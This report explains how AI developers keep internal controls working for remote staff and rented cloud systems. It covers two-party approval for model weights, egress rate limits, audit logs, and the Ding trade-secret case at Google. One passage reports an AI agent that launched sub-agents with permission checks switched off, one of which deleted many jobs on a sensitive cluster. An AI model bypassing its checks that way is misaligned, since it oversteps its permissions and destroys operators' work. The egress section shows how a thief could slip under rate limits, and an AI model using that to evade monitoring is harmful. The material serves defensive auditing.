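# Keeping an AI developer's internal safety controls working when staff are remote and systems run in the cloud

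## The four controls and how anyone can tell that they work

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train AI models at the limit of what the technology can currently do. Like banks and drug makers, they run internal controls, which are rules and mechanisms that govern their own people and machines. The four that matter most for safety are limits on who can reach the models, the division of sensitive tasks between people, fixed procedures for safety tests, and logs. In a single office, a manager can confirm some of this by looking. But staff, contractors and outside testers now often work elsewhere, on computers that the developer rents, so managers need other evidence that the controls are in force.

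Model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, need the most protection. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide from the US research institute RAND, advises developers to encrypt the weights, restrict access by role and keep them on secure servers rather than local devices. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests does not protect against a thief who has the file. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) makes this point in arguing that auditors should look beyond the model to the systems around it.

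Many people need to work with the weights, but few need a copy. Researchers train the model further and study how it behaves, engineers run it for customers, and outside evaluators test it before release. Gomez and colleagues name among such evaluators METR, which looks for dangerous capabilities; Apollo Research, which tests for scheming and deception; and Irregular, which tests for hacking skill. A large model runs on many specialised chips in a data centre, which often belongs to a cloud provider because renting is quicker than building. So even employees at headquarters reach the model over a network, as do contractors at home and evaluators in other firms' offices.

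### What the four controls are

Access control is the rules and mechanisms that determine which people and programs can reach which systems and data. At an AI company, it might let a researcher send questions to an unreleased model but not download its weights. It usually follows the principle of least privilege, which means each person gets only the access their task requires.

Segregation of duties divides a sensitive task so that no one person can both carry it out and approve or check it. For example, an engineer who wants to copy the weights to a new group of servers files a request, and a colleague must approve it before the transfer can start. When the second person's approval unlocks access, the arrangement is called two-party control. Segregation of duties must also apply to the people who run the controls. If the administrator who grants permissions can edit the record of who received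 them, the record is a poor check on that administrator.

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do, and its results inform decisions about safeguards and release. The control is the evaluation procedure, which sets in advance which version of the model the team tests, with which tools, in what kind of sandbox (an isolated computing environment), and which result calls for stronger safeguards. Before a release, for instance, a team might confirm that the sandbox has no route to the internet, then run a set of hacking tasks on the final version of the model. If somebody skips the sandbox check, the test may still produce a normal-looking score.

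Logging produces the audit log, a time-stamped record of which person or program did what on a system, kept for later checking. A useful entry would show that a named account tried to open a weights file from a particular laptop at 02:14 on a certain date, and that it succeeded. The other three controls depend on logging because, for example, nobody can verify an approval months later if it wasn't recorded.

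### Design, installation and operation

A control can be written down but never put in place, or it can work for a while and then lapse, so auditors ask separately whether a control is well designed, whether it is in place, and whether it worked throughout the period. This division is an old one in public administration. GAO's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), from the audit office of the US Congress, gives agencies a framework for designing, implementing and operating their controls. *AS 2201*, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's standard for auditors of US-listed companies, has more exact tests for design and operation. A control is designed effectively if it would meet its objective when people with the necessary authority and competence operate it as prescribed. It operates effectively if it runs as designed and the person performing it has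 that authority and competence.

Suppose the rule is that when somebody leaves the company, their account closes within a day. Checking the design means asking whether the rule would be enough if it were followed perfectly. It might cover employees but not contractors, or the office network but not the rented servers. Checking the installation means finding out whether the staff database sends a message to the login system when a person leaves. Checking the operation means counting how many of the people who left during the year still had a working account two days later.

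The PCAOB names four ways of finding out and ranks them by how much evidence they ordinarily produce. Applied to the rule about leavers, they look like this, from weakest to strongest:

1. Inquiry: the auditor asks the head of IT whether accounts close on time.
2. Observation: the auditor watches an administrator close one.
3. Inspection: the auditor compares the list of departures with the times at which the accounts closed.
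4. Re-performance: the auditor has the company create a test employee, marks that person as departed, waits a day and tries to log in.

The PCAOB does not accept inquiry alone as support for a conclusion that a control is effective. The head of IT may answer honestly and still be mistaken. Observation is better, but it covers a single moment, and people tend to follow the procedure when an auditor is in the room. Inspection can cover the whole year if the records are complete and unaltered. Re-performance depends least on anyone's word, but a login that fails today does not show that it would have failed last spring, and testing that spans a longer period counts for more under the standard. In practice, an auditor wants re-performance to test the mechanism and records to cover the months in between.

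Two further rules in the standard bear on AI companies. An auditor needs less evidence to conclude that a control is failing than to conclude that it works, so a single successful login by a long-departed contractor can be strong evidence of failure. The PCAOB also accepts that a control may deviate now and then and still count as effective. That tolerance makes sense for accounts, where the worry is an error large enough to mislead investors and where a company can correct its books. The standard's ranking of evidence carries over to AI developers fairly well, but its tolerance for occasional deviations probably should not, because one unauthorised copy of a model's weights is a total loss that the developer cannot reverse.

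### What distance changes

Some checking happens automatically in an office. Guards recognize employees, coworkers notice a stranger at somebody's desk, and employees use machines that the company bought and set up. Over a network, someone using a stolen password looks the same as its owner. The endpoint, meaning the laptop or other device a person connects from, also becomes part of the security boundary, because malicious software on it can do whatever the logged-in user can do.

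Security engineers have a general answer to this called zero trust, which Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020) set out in *Zero Trust Architecture*, a US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publication usually cited as SP 800-207. The older approach secured the edge of the company's network and trusted whatever was inside. Rose and colleagues tell designers to assume that an attacker is already inside, and to trust no user or device because of where it is or who owns it. They compare the older approach to an airport, where everyone who has passed the security checkpoint can move freely around the departure area. Under zero trust, the checkpoint is placed as close as possible to each gate.

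Suppose a researcher at home asks to open a session on a server that holds an unreleased model. The request goes to the policy engine, which checks who is asking and whether the laptop is up to date and managed by the company. It may also take into account the time, the location and the person's usual behaviour. It then grants or denies the request and logs the decision. A second component, the policy administrator, sets up the connection or refuses it, and a third, the enforcement point, monitors the session and can end it. The researcher needs separate permission for each server. A correct password from an unknown laptop is not enough, because Rose and colleagues want the device checked as well as the person.

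This helps an auditor, because the decision that a guard once made by eye now leaves a record, and anyone with permission can re-perform the control by trying to connect from an unregistered laptop. But the checkpoint doesn't control what people do once they are past it. A researcher who is authorised to open a file and intends to steal it will pass every test. An auditor also learns little from the label "zero trust", because Rose and colleagues describe their principles as an ideal and expect most organisations to combine zero trust with older perimeter defences. It is more useful to ask a developer which systems are behind which checkpoint.

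Records are the harder problem, because when a developer rents its computers, the cloud provider holds some of the evidence. The provider's tools show the developer what happened inside the developer's own account, but the provider keeps the records of who entered the building or serviced the machine. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a catalogue for federal agencies better known as SP 800-53, calls such equipment an "external system", meaning one where the organisation has no direct control over how the owner implements the required controls or over the assessment of whether they work. The organisation must either set terms with the owner, identify the controls that the owner claims to have, or prohibit such systems. Identifying claimed controls amounts to inquiry, the weakest of the four kinds of evidence, unless somebody tests the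 claims.

### What NIST asks for

Under AC-17, the catalogue's control for remote access, an organisation must write down the restrictions and connection requirements for every type of remote access it allows, and authorise each type before anyone uses it. Optionally, the organisation can also monitor remote sessions automatically, route them through a small number of managed entry points, and keep the ability to cut a connection within a set time. It can also allow powerful administrative commands to be run remotely only for defined needs and in a form that leaves evidence an assessor can use.

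NIST also says under AC-17 that a properly encrypted private connection lets an organisation treat a remote user as if they were on the internal network. This is compatible with zero trust, despite the apparent conflict, if being on the internal network gives a user no extra access. Encryption then protects the traffic but doesn't establish who is sending it.

Under AC-5, separation of duties (NIST's name for segregation of duties), an organization identifies and documents the duties that need separating, then sets system permissions to match. The permissions matter more when staff are remote, because a rule that two people must take part then depends on the software that enforces it. NIST adds that the staff who administer access should not also administer the audit functions. It also notes that violations can span several systems, so permissions that are harmless on the developer's network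 and on a rented one may be dangerous when one person holds both.

The requirements for logs are a family of controls labelled AU. FedRAMP, the US programme that assesses cloud services for government use, reproduces their current wording in *Audit and Accountability (AU)*. Each record must establish what happened, when and where, from what source, with what outcome, and who was involved. The organisation must choose which events to log and explain why they would be enough for a later investigation. It must also review the records, protect them from alteration and deletion, raise an alert when logging fails, and keep the records long enough to be useful. An optional addition is to compare the log with records of physical entry to the premises, which do not exist for an employee working from home.

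Two companies can both comply with SP 800-53 even if one reads its logs every hour and the other every quarter, because NIST deliberately leaves blanks for the organisation to fill in, such as how often to review logs, how long to keep them and how fast to close an account. Compliance also may not include the stricter options. FedRAMP's *Access Control (AC)* assigns the basic remote-access control to its classes B, C and D, but separation of duties only to C and D. It assigns dual authorisation, NIST's term for requiring two people to approve an action, to none of them. An AI developer that wants two-party control over its weights therefore has to add that requirement itself.

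### Who may do the checking

The natural candidate inside the company is internal audit, a department that examines controls and reports to the board of directors or one of its committees, so that the managers it examines cannot suppress its findings. Gomez and colleagues class access control and logging as "system-level" subjects for such a department. They expect its findings on these subjects to stay valid longer than findings about a model's behaviour, because logging systems change more slowly than models do. Developers that have signed the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must make the board or an equivalent body responsible for ensuring that someone provides this assurance.

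Outside auditors issue security certificates and reports, such as ISO 27001 and SOC 2. A "Type II" SOC 2 report is more informative than a snapshot because it covers how controls operated over a period, but it covers only the systems in its scope. *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, therefore tells auditors to confirm that the scope includes the places where the company trains and deploys its models, and to look for an independent assessment at least once a year. As of December 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that outside assurance of AI developers covered their organisational controls as a whole.

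Invited investigators, such as a research group that a developer asks to study an incident, can go deeper into a single question, but they see only what the developer agrees to show them. Under the PCAOB's rules, an auditor whose client restricts the scope of an audit must decline to give an opinion or withdraw. Those rules cover only financial reporting, so a reader of an invited investigation has to find out what the company withheld. Regulators, by contrast, can demand documents or entry where a statute allows it.

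The best evidence for all of these checkers is in logs, code and live systems, but Gomez and colleagues warn that opening these to auditors raises the risk of a leak. Each outside auditor with permission to read them is another person connecting from another laptop. The paper's remedies include tiered permissions, clean rooms and access that expires after a set time. Using these means applying the developer's access controls to the auditors who are testing them.

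## How Anthropic controls its staff's access to model weights

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which were stricter than those for any earlier model. ASL-3 applies to models that could significantly help someone with basic scientific training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but it could no longer rule it out. Half of Anthropic's report *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) covers filters on what the model tells customers. The other half covers protecting the weights from theft, and is one of the fuller public accounts of how an AI developer controls its own staff.

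Anthropic aims to protect its model weights against most attackers, including criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate spies and its own employees. A footnote limits which employees this covers. It defines an insider as a person with authorised access who could misuse it, and divides insiders into two kinds. "Basic" insiders have no access, even temporary, to systems that process weights. "Sophisticated" insiders have lasting access or can request temporary access, and ASL-3 does not cover them. Anthropic therefore does not promise to protect the weights against the people who use its approval procedure for access to them. The procedure mainly protects against an outsider who has taken over one of those people's accounts.

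### One request for the weights

Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (July 2023) set out the basic design. It proposed that nobody should have standing access, or permission that is always in force, to the most critical systems. Anyone who needed to get in would ask a coworker for temporary access and give a business reason. Anthropic compared this to a vault that opens only with two people's keys, and argued that even small AI companies could manage it.

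By May 2025 Anthropic had automated the procedure for weights. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from February of that year, fills in some of the steps around it. Suppose an engineer working from home needs to examine the weights that a training run has just produced. The request would go roughly like this:

1. The engineer connects from a company laptop. Only devices that Anthropic manages and has explicitly approved can log in to systems containing weights.
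2. The engineer confirms their identity with a hardware security key, a small physical device that works only with particular web domains. It does not respond to a fake login page at another address.
3. The engineer writes a justification.
4. A second person authorises the request there and then. An approval from last month does not count.
5. The system opens access for a limited period and then closes it automatically.

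Making access expire reduces the number of accounts a thief could use to reach the weights. If 50 engineers each need the weights for two hours a week, standing access leaves all 50 accounts useful to a thief at any moment. With expiry, those 100 hours of access are spread over a 168-hour week, so on average fewer than one account has access at a time. A thief who takes over an account without current access has to request it, which gives a colleague a chance to question the request.

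Users of privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour, which limits how long a stolen session stays useful. The system also rejects operations on sensitive resources when the request comes from outside approved network locations. Anthropic wants this rule to make stolen credentials useless on an attacker's machines. The rule offers less protection against malicious software on an engineer's laptop, because the laptop connects from an approved location.

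Anthropic does not state how long the access lasts, who may approve whose requests, or what the approver sees before deding. For public safety, it redacted part of its February 2026 description of the control. Attackers would want those details, but outsiders also need them to judge whether the second person's approval is a real check.

### Laptops, code changes and logs

An attacker who controls an engineer's laptop during an approved session doesn't need their own approval. Anthropic therefore uses binary allowlisting, which lets a laptop run only programs on an approved list, along with software that watches for suspicious behaviour. Anthropic claims only that together these block "less sophisticated malware". A skilled attacker can often work through a program already on the list, such as a web browser.

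The approval procedure is software, so a person who can rewrite it can approve their own requests. Anthropic requires a cryptographic signature on every change to code repositories that contain weights or security systems, which ties the change to the key of whoever made it. The signature is good evidence of where a change came from, but a reviewer still has to work out whether the change is harmless. Some changes need additional reviews, and designated teams own the most critical parts of the code.

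Claude helps with some of this reviewing, especially for routine changes to less sensitive files. Anthropic adopted this so that the extra checks would not slow its engineers much. Its staff also use Claude heavily to write code. When the same model writes a change and helps review it, it may miss the same problem both times, and the segregation of duties is weaker than it appears on record.

Anthropic collects security events in a central log, analyses them automatically and raises alerts about unusual activity. It also sets up honeypots, decoys that no employee has a legitimate reason to touch, so any access is suspicious. These measures are less useful when activity goes unlogged. A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes an incident that nobody could fully reconstruct. An employee gave an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by running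 commands, an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic was not logging that employee's use of AI. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted many other jobs on the cluster.

Staff noticed because the jobs had disappeared. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. The company has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping their permission checks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) reports that the company's monitoring now covers most other internal uses of agents based on its frontier models. An auditor would want to know whether the uses still uncovered include work on the clusters that hold weights.

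### Limiting how fast data can leave

An egress control limits what data may leave a computing environment, where it may go and how fast. Anthropic singles out its speed limits as unusual among more than 100 security controls because they rely on model weights being much larger than most data that legitimately leaves the environment.

A model with one trillion parameters (the individual learned numbers), stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. This is a realistic size, since Anthropic describes its weights as "multi-terabyte". A thief could copy the file in about 4.4 hours over a connection of 1 gigabit per second. At 10 megabits per second, copying it would take about 18.5 days, so the security team would have more than two weeks to notice the unusual traffic and cut the connection before the thief had the whole file.

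The calculation applies only to a thief who uses one route and sends the file at full precision. A thief who uses ten routes, each limited to 10 megabits per second, can send 100 megabits per second in total. A thief can also round each parameter to half a byte before sending it, which usually lowers the model's quality somewhat but leaves it usable.

| Size of the stolen file | At 1 Gbit/s | At 100 Mbit/s | At 10 Mbit/s |
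|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TB (two bytes per parameter) | 4.4 hours | 44 hours | 18.5 days |
| 0.5 TB (half a byte per parameter) | 1.1 hours | 11 hours | 4.6 days |

With both tricks, the time needed to copy the weights falls from 18.5 days to 11 hours, short enough to finish overnight while nobody is watching the alerts. The limit therefore has to apply to all routes combined. Because it only delays the theft, somebody also has to respond before the thief finishes copying.

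The limit on outbound data has to be high enough for legitimate traffic. Suppose a cluster sends customers 4 megabytes of text per second, or 32 megabits per second. A lower limit would cut customers off. A thief who added 10 per cent to that flow, which might look like normal variation, could copy the 2 terabytes in about 58 days. Large approved transfers are another weak point. Anthropic sells Claude directly and through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, so it presumably has to move weights between environments much faster than any such limit allows. An attacker who can use the exemption for those transfers faces no limit. The limit also doesn't stop somebody from carrying a storage drive out of the building, and it hardly affects the theft of small files. At 10 megabits per second, sending out a 2-megabyte document that describes how to train the model takes under two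 seconds.

In May 2025 Anthropic called its limits on the rate at which data can leave its systems preliminary, and expected to lower them over time until undetected theft became very difficult. It hasn't published the rates. It said another benefit of setting the limits was that it had to find out what data was leaving and why.

### What approval logs can reveal

A log that shows a second name beside every request may mean that two-party control is working, or that two colleagues are approving requests without checking them. Anthropic has not published how it distinguishes these cases. The checks below are inferred from how two-party control works, and the log entries are invented.

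| Request | Requester | Approver | Time to approve | Justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mon 09:14 | A | B | 4 seconds | Debugging test run |
| Mon 16:40 | B | A | 6 seconds | Debugging test run |
| Tue 11:05 | C | D | 5 minutes | Copy version 41 to cluster 7, ticket 2210 |
| Wed 02:31 | A | None (emergency) | None | Outage |
| Thu 10:20 | A | B | 5 seconds | Debugging test run |

Four seconds is too short to read a reason and look up the work behind it. A and B may have talked beforehand, so one fast approval proves little. But if most approvals in a year took under ten seconds and nobody refused a request, a thief using A's account would probably have got approval too. An auditor can test the control by submitting a request with a nonsensical reason from a test account and checking whether anyone objects.

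Suppose two staff members, A and B, approve each other's access requests. In a team of ten where any colleague may approve, each of the other nine would handle about 11 per cent of A's requests if approvers were chosen at random. If B handles 90 per cent, the control depends on a single relationship, and either of them could exploit the other's trust. There can be an innocent explanation, particularly when staff are remote and only A and B share a time zone. Letting the system choose the approver from a larger group would remove the pattern without accusing anyone.

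C's justification names a version, a destination cluster and a ticket, so an auditor can check that the ticket exists and that C copied that version to that cluster and did nothing else. "Debugging test run" gives an auditor little to check because it would fit almost any action. When the same phrase appears beside hundreds of requests, people have probably learned that nobody reads the justifications.

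Emergency access is legitimate when, for example, an outage at 2:30 a.m. may need fixing before a colleague wakes up. It is also the easiest way to avoid involving the second person. For Wednesday's entry, the auditor would check whether an outage really occurred and whether somebody reviewed A's session the next day. A rising number of emergencies suggests that staff find the normal procedure too slow and are bypassing it.

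All these checks can miss access that bypassed the approval system, because the approval log contains only requests made through it. The most important test is to compare that log with the storage system's own record of who opened the weights. Each time the file was opened, there should be a matching approval that was still valid at that moment. If there isn't, a person or program was able to bypass the approval system.

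Anthropic's closest published plan is in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals with deadlines. By 1 January 2027, Anthropic aims to keep central records of all its critical AI development and use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by insiders, including AI systems. The public goal does not mention approvals, though they would be an obvious thing to include.

### The evidence that Anthropic offers

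Anthropic supports its account with a SOC 2 Type 2 report, an ISO 27001 certificate for information security management, an ISO 42001 certificate for AI management, and a Level 2 listing from the Cloud Security Alliance. Outsiders cannot learn from these how often Anthropic's engineers approve each other's requests without reading them.

Outside experts attack the company's systems in penetration tests. For the weights, these tests could be the best evidence on the list, because the testers attempt what the controls are meant to prevent. Anthropic does not publish how far the testers got. It does report that outside auditors examined its initial ASL-3 controls and suggested important improvements, but the auditors examined the design of the controls, not their daily operation.

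Anthropic also reports that 5.2 per cent of its employees worked on security or in "security-adjacent" roles, just above the bottom of the 5 to 10 per cent that its standard anticipated. The figure depends on which roles count as adjacent. It also measures effort rather than whether the controls work, since a company with twice the share could still leave an old account open.

The most informative passage is the list of work still to do, which includes "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" and keeping better track of whether staff resolve exceptions on time. An exception is a case in which the company has agreed that a rule does not apply, and a bypass is a way around the rule. So Anthropic knew when it activated ASL-3 that some of its controls had gaps. Most large organisations could truthfully say the same, and Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing it.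 But it did not say how many exceptions and bypasses there were or which controls they affected. Those details matter because an exception to the rule on laptop software is much less serious than an exception to two-party control over weights.

### The hardening of 2026

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Earlier editions defined ASL-3 partly by listing required controls, an approach Anthropic came to consider too rigid. The February Risk Report instead names ten notable controls, including two-party approval, egress limits, approved devices and hourly logins. The added flexibility lets Anthropic replace a weak control quickly, but it also leaves outside auditors with fewer fixed commitments to test.

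According to the blogger, Anthropic's second Risk Report, in August, again listed ten such controls. This time Anthropic redacted caveats on six of them without saying which, so outsiders cannot tell whether two-party control is one of the six.

Anthropic's April risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, came between the two reports. In it, Anthropic acknowledged errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It judged that these errors posed no significant safety risk with that model, but that the same standard of rigour would be too low for more capable ones.

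That month the security team began a company-wide effort that took priority over other work, including research where necessary. The team had concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences, because Mythos would attract well-resourced attackers and Anthropic now had too many AI agents at work internally for the usual methods of control. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new features. Each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its normal work, and Anthropic reports that most had done so by early summer.

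Anthropic reduced the number of "human and automated accounts with standing access" to systems containing weights or customer data, but did not publish how many accounts it had removed or how many remained. Some accounts still had standing access nearly three years after the company proposed that nobody should have it to critical systems. Automated accounts are hard to put under two-party control because a program that loads the weights every few minutes cannot wait for a colleague's approval each time. A thief who takes over such a program may therefore never have to file a request.

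The company also set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, so data can go only to approved destinations. The speed limit applies to every destination, so it would still slow down a thief who found an approved one. Anthropic could test both controls by trying to send a large dummy file to an unapproved server and then to an approved one. The first transfer should fail, and the second should be slow enough that an alert goes off before it finishes.

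Anthropic aims to complete "a strong majority" of a list of further security improvements by 1 July 2027. In October 2026 it added goals for the physical security of data centres, which matters more as the company builds its own.

### How this compares with RAND's levels and with other developers

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, defines the five security levels that the field usually uses. Each level describes the attackers that a developer could probably stop. Level 1 covers amateurs, level 2 covers professionals making opportunistic attempts, and level 3 covers criminal syndicates and insiders. Level 4 covers routine operations by the world's most capable hacking organisations, mainly state agencies, and level 5 covers those agencies' top-priority operations.

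ASL-3 differs from RAND's level 3 despite the shared number. Under ASL-3, Anthropic aims to stop the criminals covered by level 3 but excludes the insiders with the most useful access. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company believes that no frontier developer, including itself, can yet stop sophisticated insiders and the most advanced state attackers.

RAND's advice on remote access becomes much stricter at higher security levels. In the near term, RAND recommends that developers keep all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, give fewer people access and harden the interfaces those people use. Anthropic's approval procedure fits that advice. For level 5, RAND calls for completely isolated networks for training and research, and for physical limits on bandwidth between the weights and the outside world. An attacker who took over the network software might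 be able to raise a limit set in software, but could not widen a physical connection. If the network were completely isolated, an engineer could not open the weights from home, even with a colleague's approval.

Anthropic has begun to explore isolated networks. Its *Previous goals*, an archive of its roadmap, includes a small prototype of these networks with a few restricted remote connections, which the company calls "green lines". In May 2026 it postponed the first phase from 15 May to 30 September and doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments to measure how much they would slow its staff down, but it had done little on the physical security that should go with them. It now plans to move some of the systems that run its models into isolated environments soon. Researchers who train and study the models need much more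 varied access, so they are probably harder to isolate.

OpenAI has described a procedure much like Anthropic's. In *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024), it wrote that access to stored research weights needs approval from more than one person and expires unless somebody renews it. Its research environment also allowed outbound traffic only to approved destinations, about two years before Anthropic reported blocking such traffic by default on its clusters. However, publication dates don't reliably show when a company introduced a control, and OpenAI's description is as hard for outsiders to verify as Anthropic's.

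Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has published more about its security targets than about its procedures. The February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* recommends a RAND security level for each dangerous capability, from level 2 for models that could help make weapons of mass destruction up to level 4 for models that could fully automate the work of its AI research teams. Using RAND's levels makes the targets easy to compare with those of other companies. But the framework does not explain what happens when a Google researcher asks for the weights, such as who approves the request or when the permission ends.

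## Remote employees and the theft of AI files at Google

On 21 May 2022 Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, uploaded 129 files from his work laptop to a personal cloud account, according to the news magazine The Wire China, which reported on his trial. He kept uploading files for almost a year. Google discovered this in late December 2023, when someone outside the company reported that Ding had been promoting his own start-up in Beijing. Google had long held records that could have exposed him, but nobody had compared them.

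In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires that the thief knew or intended that a foreign government would benefit. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage verdicts because he found too little evidence of that intent (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). The theft convictions stand, and on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year less a day in prison (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). The Justice Department is appealing the espionage ruling (Associated Press, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*, 2026), and Ding is appealing his conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

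### What Ding could reach and what he took

Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on the software that runs its supercomputing data centres, where the company trains and serves its AI models. The Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) gives the fullest public account of his access. Google restricted the most sensitive documents to employees whose work related to them. Ding's job entitled him to read about the hardware, the software platform and the AI models that ran on them, so the access controls worked as designed when they gave him access to these documents.

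The charges covered designs for Google's own AI chips, for the systems that link thousands of chips together, and for the software that divides work among them. None of the seven categories of trade secrets included model weights, so a speed limit on outgoing data like Anthropic's would hardly have slowed Ding down.

The known size of the theft grew as the case went on. The Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) cited more than 500 files, and the superseding indictment a year later cited more than 1,000. By the trial, the figure was over 1,200 documents totaling more than 14,000 pages. Prosecutors claimed that 105 of the documents contained trade secrets.

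Ding's lawyers argued that the files were personal notes, kept to help him remember his work. The Wire China reports that prosecutors offered no evidence that he sent the alleged secrets to anyone, or even opened them after uploading them. An expert for the defence thought it very implausible that anyone could rebuild Google's system from the documents. These points matter for assessing how much harm Ding did, but much less for judging Google's controls, because the company didn't know that the files had left and so could not have known where they went next.

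### How Google noticed, twice

Google's security staff first became suspicious in early December 2023, when Ding uploaded 66 files to a second personal account. Some of the files contained information about Google employees, and the security staff worried that he was about to change jobs and recruit his colleagues. On 8 December Bradley Fuller, a senior investigator, questioned him by video at 9 a.m. California time. Ding was in China, where it was 1 a.m. Fuller later testified that the room was very dark and that Ding did not seem to be in the office.

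Ding told Fuller that he had no other job and wasn't looking for one. He signed a statement that he had searched his devices and accounts and permanently deleted everything that came from Google. Fuller then closed the case.

A signed statement is a form of inquiry, the weakest kind of audit evidence, and this one gave Google no assurance. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage And Theft*, Ding downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned. He resigned on 26 December, so he downloaded them after signing the statement. Google could have tested the statement by searching the logs for his earlier uploads. It ran that search three weeks later, after the outside tip, and found them.

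Google suspended Ding's network access within about an hour of the tip, late in the evening, but did not lock his laptop until the next morning. In between, he entered the campus with a guest badge, failed several times to log in, and deleted thousands of files from the laptop. This did little to hide the theft, because the laptop's activity log recorded the deletion and the FBI later found the copies in his personal account. A more careful thief might have destroyed evidence that existed nowhere else. When a company suspends someone, it should block their laptop, network account and building access at the same time.

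### Why the copying went unnoticed

Ding used a laptop that Google had issued and registered, so it would have passed a device check. Google also ran data loss prevention software, which monitors transfers for confidential material leaving the company. Matt Linton, a member of the Google team that investigated Ding, testified that the form in which Ding copied the documents made them harder for this software to recognise.

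The logs still recorded the transfers. Google said it missed them because its software records about six million uploads and downloads from company devices every day. Over the roughly eleven months that Ding was uploading files, that is about 2 billion events. If each of his 1,200 documents counted as one event, about one event in 1.7 million was his. A filter that wrongly flagged one ordinary event in 10,000 would raise 600 false alarms a day, and checking them at ten minutes each would take a dozen people working full time.

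Grouping the events by person makes the problem much easier. A rule that flagged anyone who sent more than 100 files to a personal account in one day would have caught Ding on the first day. It would also have flagged some people saving family photographs, but a reviewer can usually clear those cases quickly.

Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence official who tracks Chinese espionage cases, called Google's handling of the insider threat "horrific". That seems too harsh for May 2022, when Ding's files were a few among billions, but it is easier to defend for December 2023, when an investigator had Ding's name and could search the logs for it.

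### Four records of where a person is

Google's investigators found surveillance footage of an intern scanning Ding's badge at the office in California on 4, 6 and 8 December 2023, while he was in China. According to the superseding indictment, the intern told Google that Ding had asked for this so that he would appear to be working from his office. She testified at the trial that Ding had not told her he was going to China to raise money.

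Google had a control for this situation. It collected badge scans, login addresses and authentication records in one database, and a login from one place combined with a badge scan in another was supposed to generate an "Impossible Location Signal" and notify the security team. Yet The Wire China reports that Google failed to flag the conflict between the locations of Ding's laptop and his badge. If the signal never fired, engineers need to repair the rule or the data that feeds it, but more data will not help if the signal fired and nobody acted on it.

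Prosecutors described this control because US law treats information as a trade secret only if its owner took reasonable measures to protect it. They needed Google's security to look sound, so the indictment is good evidence of how Google designed its controls but not of how well they worked.

Comparison is necessary because each record establishes less than it seems to.

| Record | What it establishes | How it can mislead |
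|---|---|---|
| Badge scan | The badge was at the door | A colleague may be carrying it |
| Network address | Where the connection appears to come from | The traffic may pass through a relay elsewhere |
| Device identity | Which laptop connected | Somebody else may be operating it |
| Travel record | Which trips the employee reported | The employee may have reported nothing |

Suppose an engineer's badge opens a door in California, and five minutes later the engineer's laptop logs in from an address in Beijing, about 9,500 kilometres away. The travel system shows no trip. Nobody can cover that distance in five minutes, so the badge record, the login record or both must be misleading. If the login had come 14 hours after the scan, the engineer could have flown there, and the only open question would be the missing travel report.

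The reviewer should first check for ordinary errors. The two systems' clocks may disagree, or the database that matches network addresses to places may be out of date. If neither error explains the conflict, the reviewer should save the logs and the door footage before the systems overwrite them, then watch the footage. If it shows a colleague using the engineer's badge, the engineer is much more likely to be in Beijing. If it shows the engineer, somebody else may be using the engineer's account, and the security team should cut off the session at once.

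The reviewer should then hold a video call and ask where the engineer is before mentioning the conflict. An honest person who forgot to report a trip can answer easily. Meanwhile, the security team can suspend access to the most sensitive systems and leave email working, which protects the files without treating the engineer as a thief. Someone should also search the engineer's transfers over at least the past year, even if the explanation sounds good. Fuller's call with Ding took place on one of the days when the intern scanned the badge. If Fuller had checked that day's badge and login records, he would have had reason to keep the case open.

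Many conflicts will have nothing to do with theft. The intern testified that after Google began requiring staff to return to the office in 2023, it was not uncommon for employees to scan badges for one another. Presumably they did so because a scan counted as attendance. Using badge data to enforce attendance gives staff a reason to falsify the data, which makes it less reliable for the security team.

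### When the person hired is somebody else

Ding was who he claimed to be, but US prosecutors have also pursued a scheme in which North Korean programmers use stolen or invented American identities to get remote jobs at US companies and earn money for their government. The employer posts a laptop to a US address, where an accomplice plugs it in and sets it up so that the programmer can operate it from abroad. Investigators call a house full of such laptops a laptop farm.

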